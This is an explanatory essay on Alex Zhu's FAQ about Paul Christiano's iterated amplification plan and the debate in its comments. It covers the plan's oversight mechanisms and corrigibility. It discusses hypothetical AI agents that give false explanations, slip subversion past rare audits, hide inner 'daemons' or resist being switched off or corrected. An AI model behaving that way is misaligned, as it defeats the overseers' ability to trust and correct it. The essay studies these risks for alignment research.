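# Alex Zhu's "Paul's research agenda FAQ" and the case for iterated amplification

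## What the FAQ is and what future it hopes for

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* answers questions about Paul Christiano's plan for building very powerful artificial intelligence that acts in its users' interests. Alex Zhu, who writes online as zhukeepa, posted the FAQ on 1 July 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the argument about risks from AI. Christiano's plan is to train each AI system with the help of a team of slightly weaker ones, and then to put copies of the new system on the team that trains the next. Researchers call this iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification, after its two alternating steps.

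The plan addresses the alignment problem, which for Zhu means getting an AI to try to help its operator and not work against them. The problem gets harder as AI systems become more capable, because people can check the work of a program that knows less than they do, but one that knows far more could give advice that only looks good, and its trainers would still reward it. Christiano described where this could lead on AXRP (2021), a podcast of interviews with AI safety researchers. If inhuman systems do almost all of a society's work and want something at odds with what people want, his best guess is that the systems get their way, because they greatly outnumber the people.

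In mid-2018 Christiano was doing alignment research at OpenAI, about a year after finishing a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. Zhu had come first in the 2012 US Math Olympiad. He also worked at AlphaSheets, a startup that Google bought for its staff, according to the introduction to *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion* (2024).

### Whose views these are

Zhu wrote the FAQ because Christiano's plan had confused him. He discussed it with others who shared his confusions and went back to Christiano many times to clear them up, and the FAQ covers the questions that kept recurring. He warns that it is neither an introduction to the plan nor an "airtight defense" of it. He refers newcomers to a summary by Ajeya Cotra, and anyone who wants the earlier debate to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jessica Taylor and Wei Dai. Unless he states otherwise, everything in the FAQ is his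 own understanding of Christiano's views.

The FAQ is Zhu's account of Christiano's views, but Christiano checked it. He found serious errors in earlier drafts and asked Zhu to correct them. He then endorsed the result as a reasonable representation of his views, with no major disagreements, though he might have put many small points differently. Zhu recorded this in a note marked as a later addition to the post. The endorsement mattered to readers such as Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading sceptic of the plan, who wrote in the comments that he did not want to put a lot of effort into arguing with the FAQ until he knew how far Christiano agreed with it.

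The FAQ is good evidence of what Christiano believed in the summer of 2018, but his own essays and his replies under the post are a better guide when the exact wording of a claim matters.

The endorsement also lends little support to two passages where Zhu admits that he is still confused. Both involve HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an imagined tree of reasoners in which each can pass sub-questions to copies of itself. Christiano uses the tree to describe the kind of thinking his assistants could do. Zhu writes that he does not fully understand in what sense such a tree would approve of a trained agent's thinking, or what that implies about the agent's abilities. He is also unsure how a tree of people who know no calculus would work out how to build a rocket. His guess is that they could store what they learn in a shared memory and act as workers in a larger mind, like ants in a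 colony, but he would like to see someone work out the details. These gaps concern what the assistants could do and do not affect the account of what they are for.

### The loop

The process begins with a weak assistant. Zhu's example is a question-answering program trained on all of Wikipedia, like Wolfram|Alpha but much better. It could combine facts into answers that nobody had written down. Its trainers can restrict it, for instance by capping how long it reflects on a question, so that it stays too weak to do anything dangerous without their noticing.

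In the next step, amplification, the trainers let the assistant run for much longer, or they have many copies split up a task with a person in charge. The group gives better answers than a single copy would, but it is slow and expensive. Distillation reduces the expense by training one new agent to do much of what the whole group does, only faster. That agent becomes the assistant for the next round.

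With H for the human and A₀ for the first assistant, the whole scheme fits on a line:

Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Distillation should produce an agent Aₙ₊₁ that is stronger than Aₙ but much weaker than the amplified group that trained it. Zhu compares each round to taking two steps forward and one step back. The step back is deliberate, because it ensures that the overseer, which is the person together with a team of earlier assistants, is always more capable than the agent it judges. The person does most of the judging in the early rounds but contributes very little in the late ones, when several copies of the current system together oversee the training of its successor.

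LessWrong's topic page on *Iterated Amplification* summarizes the process in one sentence, in which each AI helps to build a "slightly smarter and still aligned AI". The loop described so far explains how each AI can be slightly smarter than the last, but keeping it aligned requires other mechanisms, mainly audits of each new agent's reasoning.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, is the standard illustration of the loop. Its neural network takes a position and assigns each possible move a probability of being the right one. The network alone plays quickly but not especially well, so the program runs a search before each move. It plays out many possible continuations, using the network to choose which ones to explore, and produces revised probabilities. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, and the search shows that the move wins a large group of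 stones. The search might raise the figure to 60%. Training then adjusts the network so that next time it gives something close to 60% without searching. The next search starts from this better network, looks further ahead in the lines that matter, and improves on it again. Search is the amplification, and training the network to match the search is the distillation. The program started from random play and became stronger than any human player without training on any human games.

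Zhu thinks iterated amplification applied to Go would not differ much from the way AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, trains. Christiano pointed out in the comments that for the method to work on Go, you already need a procedure that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power, such as exhaustive search. No computer could ever finish that search, but it would find the best move. The general plan needs an equivalent for every task people care about, some way of putting assistants together that would be both safe and capable with unlimited computing power. Christiano agreed that this is a great reason to expect amplification to be hard.

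Zhu warns that people mistake the comparison with AlphaGo Zero for the whole plan. They imagine running one aligned assistant for longer, training a new assistant to imitate it, running that one for longer, and so on. He writes that this captures how the assistants become more capable but leaves out what would keep them aligned, such as inspecting what a new agent is thinking. The omission is easy to miss in Go, because the rules determine who won and a network that learns to play badly loses. There is no similarly clear test of whether an assistant's advice served its operator. Ten days after the FAQ appeared, Alex Mennen took up the distinction in a LessWrong post on the AlphaGo Zero metaphor, with "capabilities versus alignment" in its title.

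### What the assistants are for

The plan Zhu describes aims to let people build arbitrarily powerful assistants with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. These assistants should be competitive with unaligned AGI and "only try to help their operators". In particular, they should never try to kill or manipulate their operators.

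He then spends more words on what the plan does not promise. People tend to picture a safe AGI as a silver bullet for everything humans care about, and he wants them to picture a tool. The plan does not aim to create assistants that can:

- prevent nuclear wars
- prevent evil dictatorships
- make centuries' worth of philosophical progress
- negotiate effectively with distant superintelligences
- solve the value specification problem, that is, spell out what humans value precisely enough for a machine to pursue it

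Zhu thinks an "arbitrarily powerful" assistant would help prevent nuclear war in the way that capable staff would. He asks the reader to imagine 1,000 competent people working together for ten years, who could make substantial progress on preventing nuclear war or on working out how to do philosophy well. Hardly anyone can assemble and pay for 10,000 person-years of such work, and an AGI assistant might deliver similar benefits in far less time and at a much lower cost. But the assistant cannot guarantee the result. If the operators never ask for help with preventing a war, or ask and then ignore the advice, the plan has still succeeded by its own standard.

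Christiano had drawn the same boundary that April, when he argued that the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants needs its own name, to distinguish it from problems like understanding what humans want or solving philosophy. In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained why solving the narrow problem might be enough. He had once believed that an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He came to think that if a system respects people's short-term preferences well enough, they can correct course later, so nobody has to get the full complexity of human values right at the outset.

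One reader commented that "substantially assist humans" undersold the plan, because Christiano wanted aligned systems to be at least 90% as efficient as competing unaligned ones at accomplishing arbitrary objectives. Zhu had not dropped this aim, since his opening sentence includes the word "competitive", but the reader was right about the emphasis. The 90% standard rises with the abilities of unaligned systems, while the team of 1,000 stays fixed. If an unaligned system could do the work of a million people, an aligned one would have to do the work of 900,000. The team is best read as an illustration of the kind of help on offer, and the 90% as the standard the plan has to meet.

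The standard is that high because if a safe system falls well short of it, people will be tempted to use an unsafe one that gets more done, and those who refuse will lose ground to those who don't. Christiano made a related point on AXRP when the host, Daniel Filan, asked why a society could not take work back from AI systems that had gone wrong. Christiano replied by asking what people would be delegating to if not their AI.

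### A race, a treaty and a war

In Zhu's picture of how the assistants might be used, two countries are in an arms race to build AGI. Both know the technology could wipe out humanity, but neither wants to limit the power of its own systems. Both follow Christiano's plan, so their systems stay under their operators' control. The assistants then help the operators broker an international treaty, and a period of peace and stability follows. During that period, researchers solve the foundational problems of AI safety "in earnest", including those on MIRI's agenda, which concerns the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason. People build an AI that repeatedly improves itself only after that, when they can prove it is safe.

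In this story, Christiano's assistants are a stopgap. They get the world through the race and to a point where it can take its time, and the permanent answer comes from a different kind of research, much of it by people who doubted his plan. The operators also have a lot to do. The assistants help with a treaty, but two governments have to want one, and it has to last until the foundational work is done. Zhu does not estimate how long that work would take or how likely either government is to sign.

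He also gives a darker version, in which the countries go to war, the side with the more powerful AGI wins decisively, and it sets up a world government. He grants that this outcome is worse, but people would still be alive and in charge. He thinks the most urgent problem in AI strategy is keeping a race to the bottom on safety from killing everyone, and the plan deals with that one problem. He calls the result a substantial improvement on the status quo but doesn't call it a win.

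Christiano saw the race somewhat differently. He found "arms race" too narrow a term, because even without competition people would hurry to deploy AI to be richer next year. He guessed that the problem might then be a third as large. He also thought the first developers were unlikely to have much of a lead, since they would probably be working in a world already full of AI that was almost as good. On that view, a single decisive victory is one of the less likely outcomes, and safe systems must keep pace with unsafe ones even more constantly.

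Zhu next addresses the objection that all this might end in a world dictatorship, rule by people too philosophically incompetent to capture most of the possible value in the universe, or some other dystopia. "Sure, maybe," he answers, but that would still be better than a paperclip maximizer killing us all. (The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything else, including people, to make more.) He considers how humanity should govern itself after AGI an extremely important but separate question. He thinks technical safety work helps a little with it, but policy and social influence are more natural ways to approach it. Christiano's plan covers only how to build arbitrarily powerful systems that stay under their operators' control.

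The reply is hard to fault as a comparison with extinction, but it is less convincing to someone who fears that the dictatorship would be permanent. The case for leaving human values unspecified was that people could correct course later. Under a world government that nobody can remove, only those in charge could do that, and an assistant that only tries to help its operators would help them stay in power.

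## The FAQ's argument that such assistants would be safe and capable

All of these futures depend on assistants that actually try to help their operators. Zhu's argument that Christiano's plan would produce such assistants starts with what the trainers reward.

### Approval instead of values

An AI that pursued a slightly wrong version of human values would have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Zhu replies in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* that the agent learns to pick actions people would approve of in the short term, as if someone had just watched it act and rated it from 1 to 5. It therefore doesn't have to learn human values.

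Christiano had earlier described the idea with a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the option with the highest expected rating. Mistakes should do less damage this way than if Arthur were given a goal. If Hugh feels apathetic and rates everything carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, which Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a carelessly specified goal would pursue the wrong thing as hard as it could, and would have a reason to hide the problem.

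Arthur can also avoid the worst outcomes without knowing much about people. In a passage Zhu quotes, Christiano wrote that an agent needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would object to being killed. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), he similarly argued that devising a plan to mislead someone is much harder than predicting that the person would object to it, so an agent that can devise such a plan should be able to predict the objection.

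Hugh still has to rate actions sensibly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing, so Arthur crosses. To prevent that, Hugh has to rate a fatal crossing far below a needless detour.

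Relying on approval limits Arthur to plans that look good to both him and Hugh. Hugh will rate a brilliant chess move poorly if he can't see the point of it. If Hugh were the only judge, Arthur's decisions could never get much better than Hugh's, which is why Christiano gives Hugh a team of assistants.

### Audits

An agent that seeks high ratings could earn them by merely seeming helpful. Zhu proposes also training the agent to explain its actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for. He compares the overseer to a meticulous boss who grills an employee about a report. The trainers reward clear answers, punish vague ones, and severely punish any attempt at subversion that an explanation reveals. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees that the explanations match what the agent is thinking. He expects honesty because it is probably the easiest way to earn the reward, since a false explanation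 has to hold up under every follow-up question.

Thorough audits take a lot of resources, so the overseer does them rarely and at random, and harsh punishment has to make up for their rarity. Zhu writes that even someone 99% confident of getting away with tax evasion wouldn't try it if the government tortured and murdered the families of the people it caught.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. (The numbers are an illustration and come from neither Zhu nor Christiano.) Let g be what the agent gains by getting away with subversion, q the chance that the overseer catches it, and L the penalty if so. Subversion is a losing bet when

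qL > (1 − q)g

With a gain of 1 and a 1% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 99. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the penalty must exceed 9,999. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough.

The argument therefore depends on detecting subversion. The chance of detection, q, is the chance that an audit happens multiplied by the chance that the audit recognises subversion when it is there. Trainers can raise the first by running more audits. The second depends on whether the overseer can understand what the agent was thinking. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem, and in 2018 he was spending most of his effort on one part of it, making an agent's thinking comprehensible.

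Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* turned the same reasoning into a training rule that makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Saunders credits the principle to Jeremy Bentham, who applied it to criminal punishment in 1789. In Saunders's main example, an agent must write an original essay using a library too big for the overseer to search. The overseer compares the essay with a few randomly chosen books. These might include any book the agent copied from, so a large enough penalty makes copying not worth the risk.

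Saunders also found side effects. An agent that isn't sure what counts as plagiarism might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because its work could accidentally resemble one of the many books on Shakespeare. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if they had any, would be hard to detect. And the rule works only if the agent correctly understands how the penalties work. It may not, because reinforcement learning teaches an agent through the rewards it receives, and a huge penalty that almost never comes up in training may teach it nothing.

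Zhu describes a potentially severe problem that remains even if an assistant's explanations are honest. Without intending to manipulate its operator, the assistant might lead them to a terrible conclusion through steps they approve of. For example, it might accidentally persuade someone to become a suicide bomber. Zhu doesn't consider this a dealbreaker, because a very smart human assistant could do the same and Christiano isn't trying to prevent that kind of outcome. He also expects that more rational people are harder to lead astray. Still, an AI could mislead millions of people at once, far more than a human assistant could.

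### Teams that go wrong together

Audits that work for a single agent may not be enough, because the overseer in the next round is a team of such agents, and a team can go wrong even if every member means well. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views. Another group takes on that task without understanding its purpose, and meets the target by counting every view three times.

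Christiano described a more worrying case. Someone on the team asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. Someone then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they make the team pursue a goal that may be mistaken, which is what training on approval was supposed to avoid.

In a reply in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Christiano rejected the argument that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He plans to start with weak agents that are free of harmful optimization and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing such optimization.

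Two techniques are supposed to help. Reliability amplification deals with failures that happen by chance. If ten agents share a task, each goes wrong 1% of the time, and one failure spoils the result, then the team goes wrong almost 10% of the time. Having several agents do the same job can bring the rate back down. Take five agents that each answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and let the majority decide. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

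0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) ≈ 94.2%

If all five make the same mistakes, as copies of one system may well do, the vote is right only 80% of the time, no better than any one of them.

Many tasks also have more than one good answer, so there may be no majority answer. Christiano proposed that three agents talk, each suggest an action, and then vote for the suggestions they approve of. This helps only if honest agents can recognise good suggestions more often than chance. The agents must also be roughly equal in ability, because a bad agent much smarter than the others could sway the vote.

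Security amplification deals with inputs that make every copy fail. If a clever argument would persuade an agent to sabotage the work, adding copies of that agent doesn't help, because the argument would persuade them too. Christiano proposed breaking the input up so that no agent sees anything complex enough to be dangerous. He measured the danger by how many random questions someone would have to generate before producing a harmful one. Ten people writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about two million a year, and he thought testing 100 million was feasible. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that that many questions would include no attack on a careful person, but "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. If a team can split every harder question into pieces below the safe level, it becomes harder to attack than any of its members. He later concluded that his proposed way of splitting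 questions could not work on its own, but he still found the general approach plausible.

### Training the next agent

The team then has to train its successor. It could use imitation learning, in which the new agent learns to predict what the team would do. Zhu agrees with the sceptic in his FAQ that this would lose details and that the losses would add up over successive rounds. If each round preserved 99% of what made the team trustworthy (a made-up figure), only about 37% would remain after 100 rounds.

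In Zhu's account, imitation only gives the new agent a starting point. Most of the assurance comes from reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and the team rewards or punishes it, as the trainers did with the first agent. The team is expensive to run, so it judges only some of the agent's actions. Christiano roughly estimated that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent, it should judge fewer than one action in ten. Trainers also use red teams, which invent situations that would tempt the agent to turn on its operators.

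The team is stronger than the agent it trains, so it should be able to check every part of the agent's plans. If the team is trustworthy, the agent should be too. But if a subversive agent gets through one round of audits, copies of it will help judge the next agent.

### Corrigibility

Even well-meaning assistants can lose track of what they are supposed to do. If you ask one to make sure things are going as planned, and it asks another, and so on, the hundredth may have a badly distorted idea of what you wanted. Zhu accepts this and says it is why the plan tries to preserve corrigibility from one agent to the next. He describes a corrigible agent as one that is aligned and also extremely cautious about whether it is aligned and cautious enough. If such an agent isn't sure what its overseer would approve of, it asks, and if the assistants on the overseeing team aren't sure either, they ask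 the human.

Christiano explains in *Corrigibility* why this property might survive a long chain of agents. Most agents would prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an error in the first agent's preferences would carry over to the rest. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may have only a rough idea of those preferences, but it can tell that the overseer would want that idea to improve. Christiano compares the series of agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than on a balance beam. He grants that some small changes to a mind would still be disastrous, and that trainers have to find designs that make such changes unlikely.

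Zhu reduces the case to two intuitions: that corrigibility has a simple core that people could easily impart to an AI, and that agents that are somewhat corrigible want to become more so. Christiano's essay differs slightly on the first. He credits the phrase "simple core" to Yudkowsky and says his own corresponding intuition is that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn. He didn't expect anyone to be able to specify corrigibility in a simple form that an algorithm could use. He put the odds at "maybe 50–50" that there is a clean concept that people could articulate in advance and that would be important in analysing AI systems. The difference matters because people could check a simple definition before relying on it, whereas a learned trait is harder to inspect. Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility could fail for the same reasons as other things machines learn.

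For readers who don't share these intuitions, Zhu compares corrigible assistants to what he calls "epistemically corrigible humans", who care deeply about the truth, know that they have biases, and look for ways to overcome them. Over time their beliefs become more accurate, and they tend to arrive at the same correct conclusions, however strange. A corrigible assistant would treat helping its operator the way these people treat finding the truth. Once past some threshold, it would keep making itself more careful. The comparison makes the idea easier to picture, but people with false beliefs often run into evidence against them. An assistant with a false idea of what is helpful may get no correction unless its overseer notices, so the argument still depends on audits.

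According to Zhu, Christiano considers a better understanding of corrigibility one of the most important research directions for his plan. He accepts that agents might not be able to learn corrigibility safely, and that it might not reinforce itself. If either turned out to be true, he would be far more pessimistic about the plan.

A corrigible assistant can still make mistakes. Zhu doesn't mind if it gets minor details of people's values wrong, because nuclear wars and other major catastrophes are easy to recognise. He answers the worry that many subtle errors could add up to a catastrophe by saying that human errors could too.

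### What the tree could work out

To compete with unsafe assistants, safe ones also have to be capable. Zhu expects them to think in ways that HCH, the imagined tree of reasoners, would approve of, so their capability depends largely on what the tree could work out. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, defines HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) by giving a person, Hugh, a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Asking the machine therefore amounts to asking a tree of copies of Hugh. If every copy passes the question along unchanged, nobody ever answers it. The tree is useful when each copy hands on smaller questions, like a mathematician who can't prove a theorem directly but knows which lemmas would be enough.

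Zhu calls this version weak HCH. In strong HCH, the copies can also talk to one another directly and use a shared memory, which in principle lets them carry out any computation. Christiano uses "HCH" to mean the strong version, although most people take it to mean the weak one. Zhu also cautions that the tree should be pictured as made up of corrigible assistants, not people. The trained agents don't have to think like a tree, and the team resembles one only while its members are dividing up a task.

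In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader called cousin_it asked what a limited tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from not knowing calculus to general relativity, if the copies could also pass around pointers to information, but he said that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

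Zhu's broader argument rests on universality, the ability to work out anything that can be worked out, given enough time. He thinks that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones, so a reasoner above a certain threshold can get anywhere if it reflects for long enough. Christiano puts most humans above the threshold and chimps below it. To make this less counterintuitive, Zhu estimates how long someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic would need to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. He supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years. He then supposes that someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. The answer is

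2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

Zhu thinks the 2,000 years are feasible because people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. He gives no evidence for the ratios. Their exact size hardly matters, since even raising each one to 1,000 would give a finite time of two trillion years. But by giving a ratio at all, he assumes that the less gifted person would always find the proof eventually. If the proof needs an idea that someone with an IQ of 120 would never have, no amount of time is enough. The thinker must also keep perfect notes and stay sane for two billion years. The estimate illustrates what universality would mean but gives little reason to believe that a simple assistant has it.

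Some abilities don't break down into steps. Zhu thinks the tree could recognise images to the extent that people can point to the features they look for. Translation is harder, as Wei Dai pointed out, because people learn it from a huge number of examples and can't explain most of what they know. Security amplification makes this worse, since no single agent is allowed to see a whole sentence. Christiano accepted that after enough rounds the team might not know any French and would have to fall back on a dictionary. He hoped that the trained agent could learn to use such outside sources well. Zhu recalls him saying that at some point you probably have to rely on brute statistical patterns that nobody can break down further. An unaligned system can use such patterns freely, so any limit on using them makes it harder for the aligned one to keep up.

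### Four open problems

Zhu lists what Christiano saw as the most important unsolved problems:

- Worst-case guarantees. Trainers need to know that an assistant will never fail catastrophically, and that training hasn't produced a subversive agent inside it, which Zhu calls a daemon. Testing alone can't settle this, because the real world will always contain situations that the testers didn't think of.
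- Transparent cognition. The overseer has to find out what concepts and facts a neural network has learned. Without this, the chance of detection in an audit could be close to zero.
- Formalizing corrigibility. Ideally, researchers would prove that Christiano's ravine exists, and that machine learning systems above some low threshold end up in it and stay there.
- Aligned capability amplification. Teams have to become more capable without becoming misaligned. Zhu asks whether they can safely break down every task that people care about without, in effect, building an AGI out of "human transistors".

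Later formal work has used a narrower sense of corrigibility than Christiano, who included keeping people informed and helping them make better decisions. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves results about a game in which an agent can either let a human switch it off or stop the human from doing so. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a method for constructing goals that don't give an AI a reason to resist changes to them.

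Zhu wrote that the agenda was "not very close" to completion. He thought the four problems might be extraordinarily difficult, and that some might require substantial progress on the mathematical research that MIRI favoured. Zhu also thought people often mistook Christiano's optimism about the agenda for a belief that he had already solved alignment. Christiano expected researchers to solve these problems well enough for the plan to work, but he had also written that the difficulty of guaranteeing worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning machine learning systems might be impossible.

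## The objections in the comments and Christiano's replies

Much of the argument under the FAQ was about whether machine learning could ever provide such guarantees. The post has 74 comments on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong. Although Yudkowsky was reluctant to argue yet, he wrote a very long comment guessing where he and Christiano disagreed, which LessWrong later published as its own chapter in a set of printed books. Christiano answered much of it, and complained more than once that Yudkowsky wasn't engaging with his basic argument.

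### Training for X and getting X

Engineers train neural networks mainly by gradient descent, in which they score the network's output and adjust its internal numbers to improve the score. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that this produces the behaviour they score for. He expected it to produce mostly that behaviour, plus "weird squiggles", meaning strange errors on particular inputs. For example, someone can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Yudkowsky thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove such errors. He also thought a powerful AI would keep running into them, because achieving anything difficult takes an unusual plan, which leads to situations that training didn't cover. He also pointed to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other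 things.

Christiano was not very worried about ordinary errors on unusual inputs, because you can fix them by training the system on those inputs. He worried more about the rare error that nobody can fix afterwards, as when an AI dismantles the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. He therefore wanted a model that never fails catastrophically, meaning in a way that people could never recover from, even if the failure happens in the lab. He hoped this would be easier than matching the intended behaviour exactly, because the AI can stay well clear of anything irreversible. This works only if keeping that wide margin doesn't make the AI's job much harder, and if trainers can tell a model that keeps the margin from one that would fail in some rare case. The second requirement is the worst-case problem from Zhu's list, so Christiano's reply narrows the objection without removing it.

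Another commenter doubted that anyone could separate avoiding catastrophes from the rest of the AI's work, and wrote down what trainers would in effect be maximising:

V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − maxₒ c(o, π(o))

Here π is the AI's rule for choosing an action a in each situation o. The function f rates individual actions, and c measures how catastrophic they are. The AI does well if its average rating is high and its worst action in any situation is harmless. But in many tasks the value of an action depends on the AI's other actions. One wrong character can crash a computer program, but a second does no further harm if the program is already broken. And if an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, a mistaken picture of the world could bias thousands of small decisions in the same direction, and a vote among copies of the AI would not correct that bias.

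Christiano replied that the overseer would have to account for such connections when rating actions, and that an unaligned AI would face similar difficulties. He suspected that his approach could compete with an unaligned AI if and only if informed oversight captured whatever that AI knew about long-term planning.

Yudkowsky also expected long delays. He understood the plan to allow about six months of extra work to get the repeated training to work, and he didn't believe anything so complicated would succeed on the first try, or even the tenth. He compared it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and another tries to spot them. GANs are hard to keep stable, and Yudkowsky wrote that in a world where Christiano's plan worked, they would have pretty much worked the first time. Christiano replied that they did. Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs,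 says he had them running the night he thought of them. Christiano would be content if alignment went about as well, since researchers can run many experiments on small systems whose failures do no lasting harm.

Christiano does need the effort of keeping AI aligned to stay small compared with the effort of making it more capable, and he needs the two to happen at the same time. He compared this to writing a cryptography library. Getting the library to work takes a while, and the first few attempts to scale it up reveal more mistakes. After that, as computers get faster, people run the same code with larger security settings and their messages stay private. Yudkowsky seemed to him to be claiming that every faster eavesdropper would require a lot of new work.

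Christiano put the odds that alignment scales this well at more than 1/3, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it doesn't. Both could therefore think that alignment will probably need continual repairs. Christiano said as much, and wanted institutions that could keep making them. Even if Yudkowsky convinced him completely on this point, he would still be far from accepting MIRI's public position. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question, and the odds one gives depend largely on which analogy one finds more natural.

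### The mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky's second disagreement is about corrigibility. He asks us to imagine a superintelligence that is perfectly competent except that it believes 51 (3 × 17) is prime. It acts on this belief even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and it never reasons its way out of it. He thinks such a mind has a fairly simple description. But he thinks training would be very unlikely to produce one, even with a large set of examples that people had labelled with how they thought someone should behave if 51 were prime, because the belief conflicts with too much else that a capable mind would work out.

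He thinks the same is true of deference. Corrigibility is probably simpler than the whole of human values, but almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from deferring to someone else. Yudkowsky can more or less imagine a person with an IQ of 100 deferring to aliens who eat babies, after a strict enough upbringing. He finds it harder to imagine that person still deferring at an IQ of 1,000, when they understand exactly how the aliens work and are rewriting their own mind.

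Christiano replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be asking whether an AI trained to be corrigible in one situation would still be corrigible in a new one. He wrote "I don't care" about that, and added that he hadn't seriously discussed relying on it in more than four years. He wanted to know whether people could combine corrigible agents into a stronger one without introducing incorrigible optimization, and how much bigger a network would have to be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job.

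When a commenter later asked why he didn't care, Christiano conceded that the phrase was "much too strong". He had meant that his plan doesn't rely on corrigibility carrying over to new situations. Other approaches do rely on this, and he cares whether it happens, but his own plan starts from more pessimistic assumptions.

The drawback of that independence is that, if good behaviour can't be trusted to carry over, trainers have to ensure it on every input the AI might meet. The 51 analogy also still matters for how much bigger the network would have to be. Zhu agreed with Yudkowsky on this point, writing in the comments that corrigibility seemed very difficult to learn for the same reasons that it seems hard to train a capable model to believe 51 is prime.

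Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the analogy. A smarter mind is more likely to notice that the belief about 51 is false, but no discovery can refute a wish to make everyone better off and let them run their own lives, because a wish isn't a claim about the world. This answers the example well, but it is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's broader worry, since an agent with its own goals might stop deferring if deference interferes with them.

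Zhu also suspected that nobody could train an AI to be corrigible without first understanding what an agent is. It isn't clear, for instance, what it would mean to be aligned with a person who constantly acts against their own better judgement. Christiano thought a complete definition was unnecessary. He wrote that people who design sails need to know enough facts about the wind but don't need to define it.

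### Birds and aeroplanes

Yudkowsky argued that if an overseer could check each step of an AI's thinking, and knew that steps which passed would add up to an intelligent, corrigible and aligned whole, the overseer would already have solved the alignment problem and could build the AI directly. He said that nobody gets an aeroplane by building birds and joining them into larger and larger platforms, because it takes an understanding of aerodynamics. He also doubted that voters would get an honest government by electing representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who elected others slightly smarter again, and so on to the top.

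Some steps are also hard for anyone to check. Yudkowsky thought that a person who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks something essential to general intelligence, at least over any reasonable amount of time. The overseer would therefore have to approve steps like "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and Yudkowsky didn't see what human judgement would add there.

Christiano agreed that being able to check every step would solve alignment, but the AI you could then build directly might be hopelessly inefficient, because you might know which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective. He also granted that any safe method of amplification would give you a safe AI without the repeated training, though one that needs a huge amount of compute, like exhaustive search in Go. The training is meant to make such an AI efficient enough to compete with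 unaligned ones. This answers the objection that the recursion is pointless, but it doesn't make it any easier to find a safe method of amplification. Christiano guessed that half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about this difficulty, and the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could provide a worst-case guarantee.

They also differed over the start of the process. Yudkowsky wrote that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. The first agent would therefore have to be very smart already, and so dangerous, with nothing better than gradient descent to align it. Christiano fully agreed that the AI trained by gradient descent has to work, and said he was nearly always talking about this case. Zhu's version of the plan needs a first assistant that is capable enough to start the process but weak enough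 to be harmless, and Yudkowsky doubts that one exists.

Five months after the post, a commenter argued that Christiano's approach was unnecessary. The commenter thought existing work on training AI from human preferences was already on the right track, and that a more complicated solution would have more bugs.

### A gap in the induction

The plan's safety argument works like a proof by induction, in which each safe team trains a safe agent for the next team. Christiano wanted each team to meet two conditions: it does its tasks well on average, and it never works against its operators, whatever the input. Wei Dai pointed out that these conditions don't ensure the next agent is safe, because the team also has to notice when something is wrong with that agent. A team that judges 999 out of 1,000 possible agents correctly does very well on average, but it could still misjudge the one that the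 trainers are actually building.

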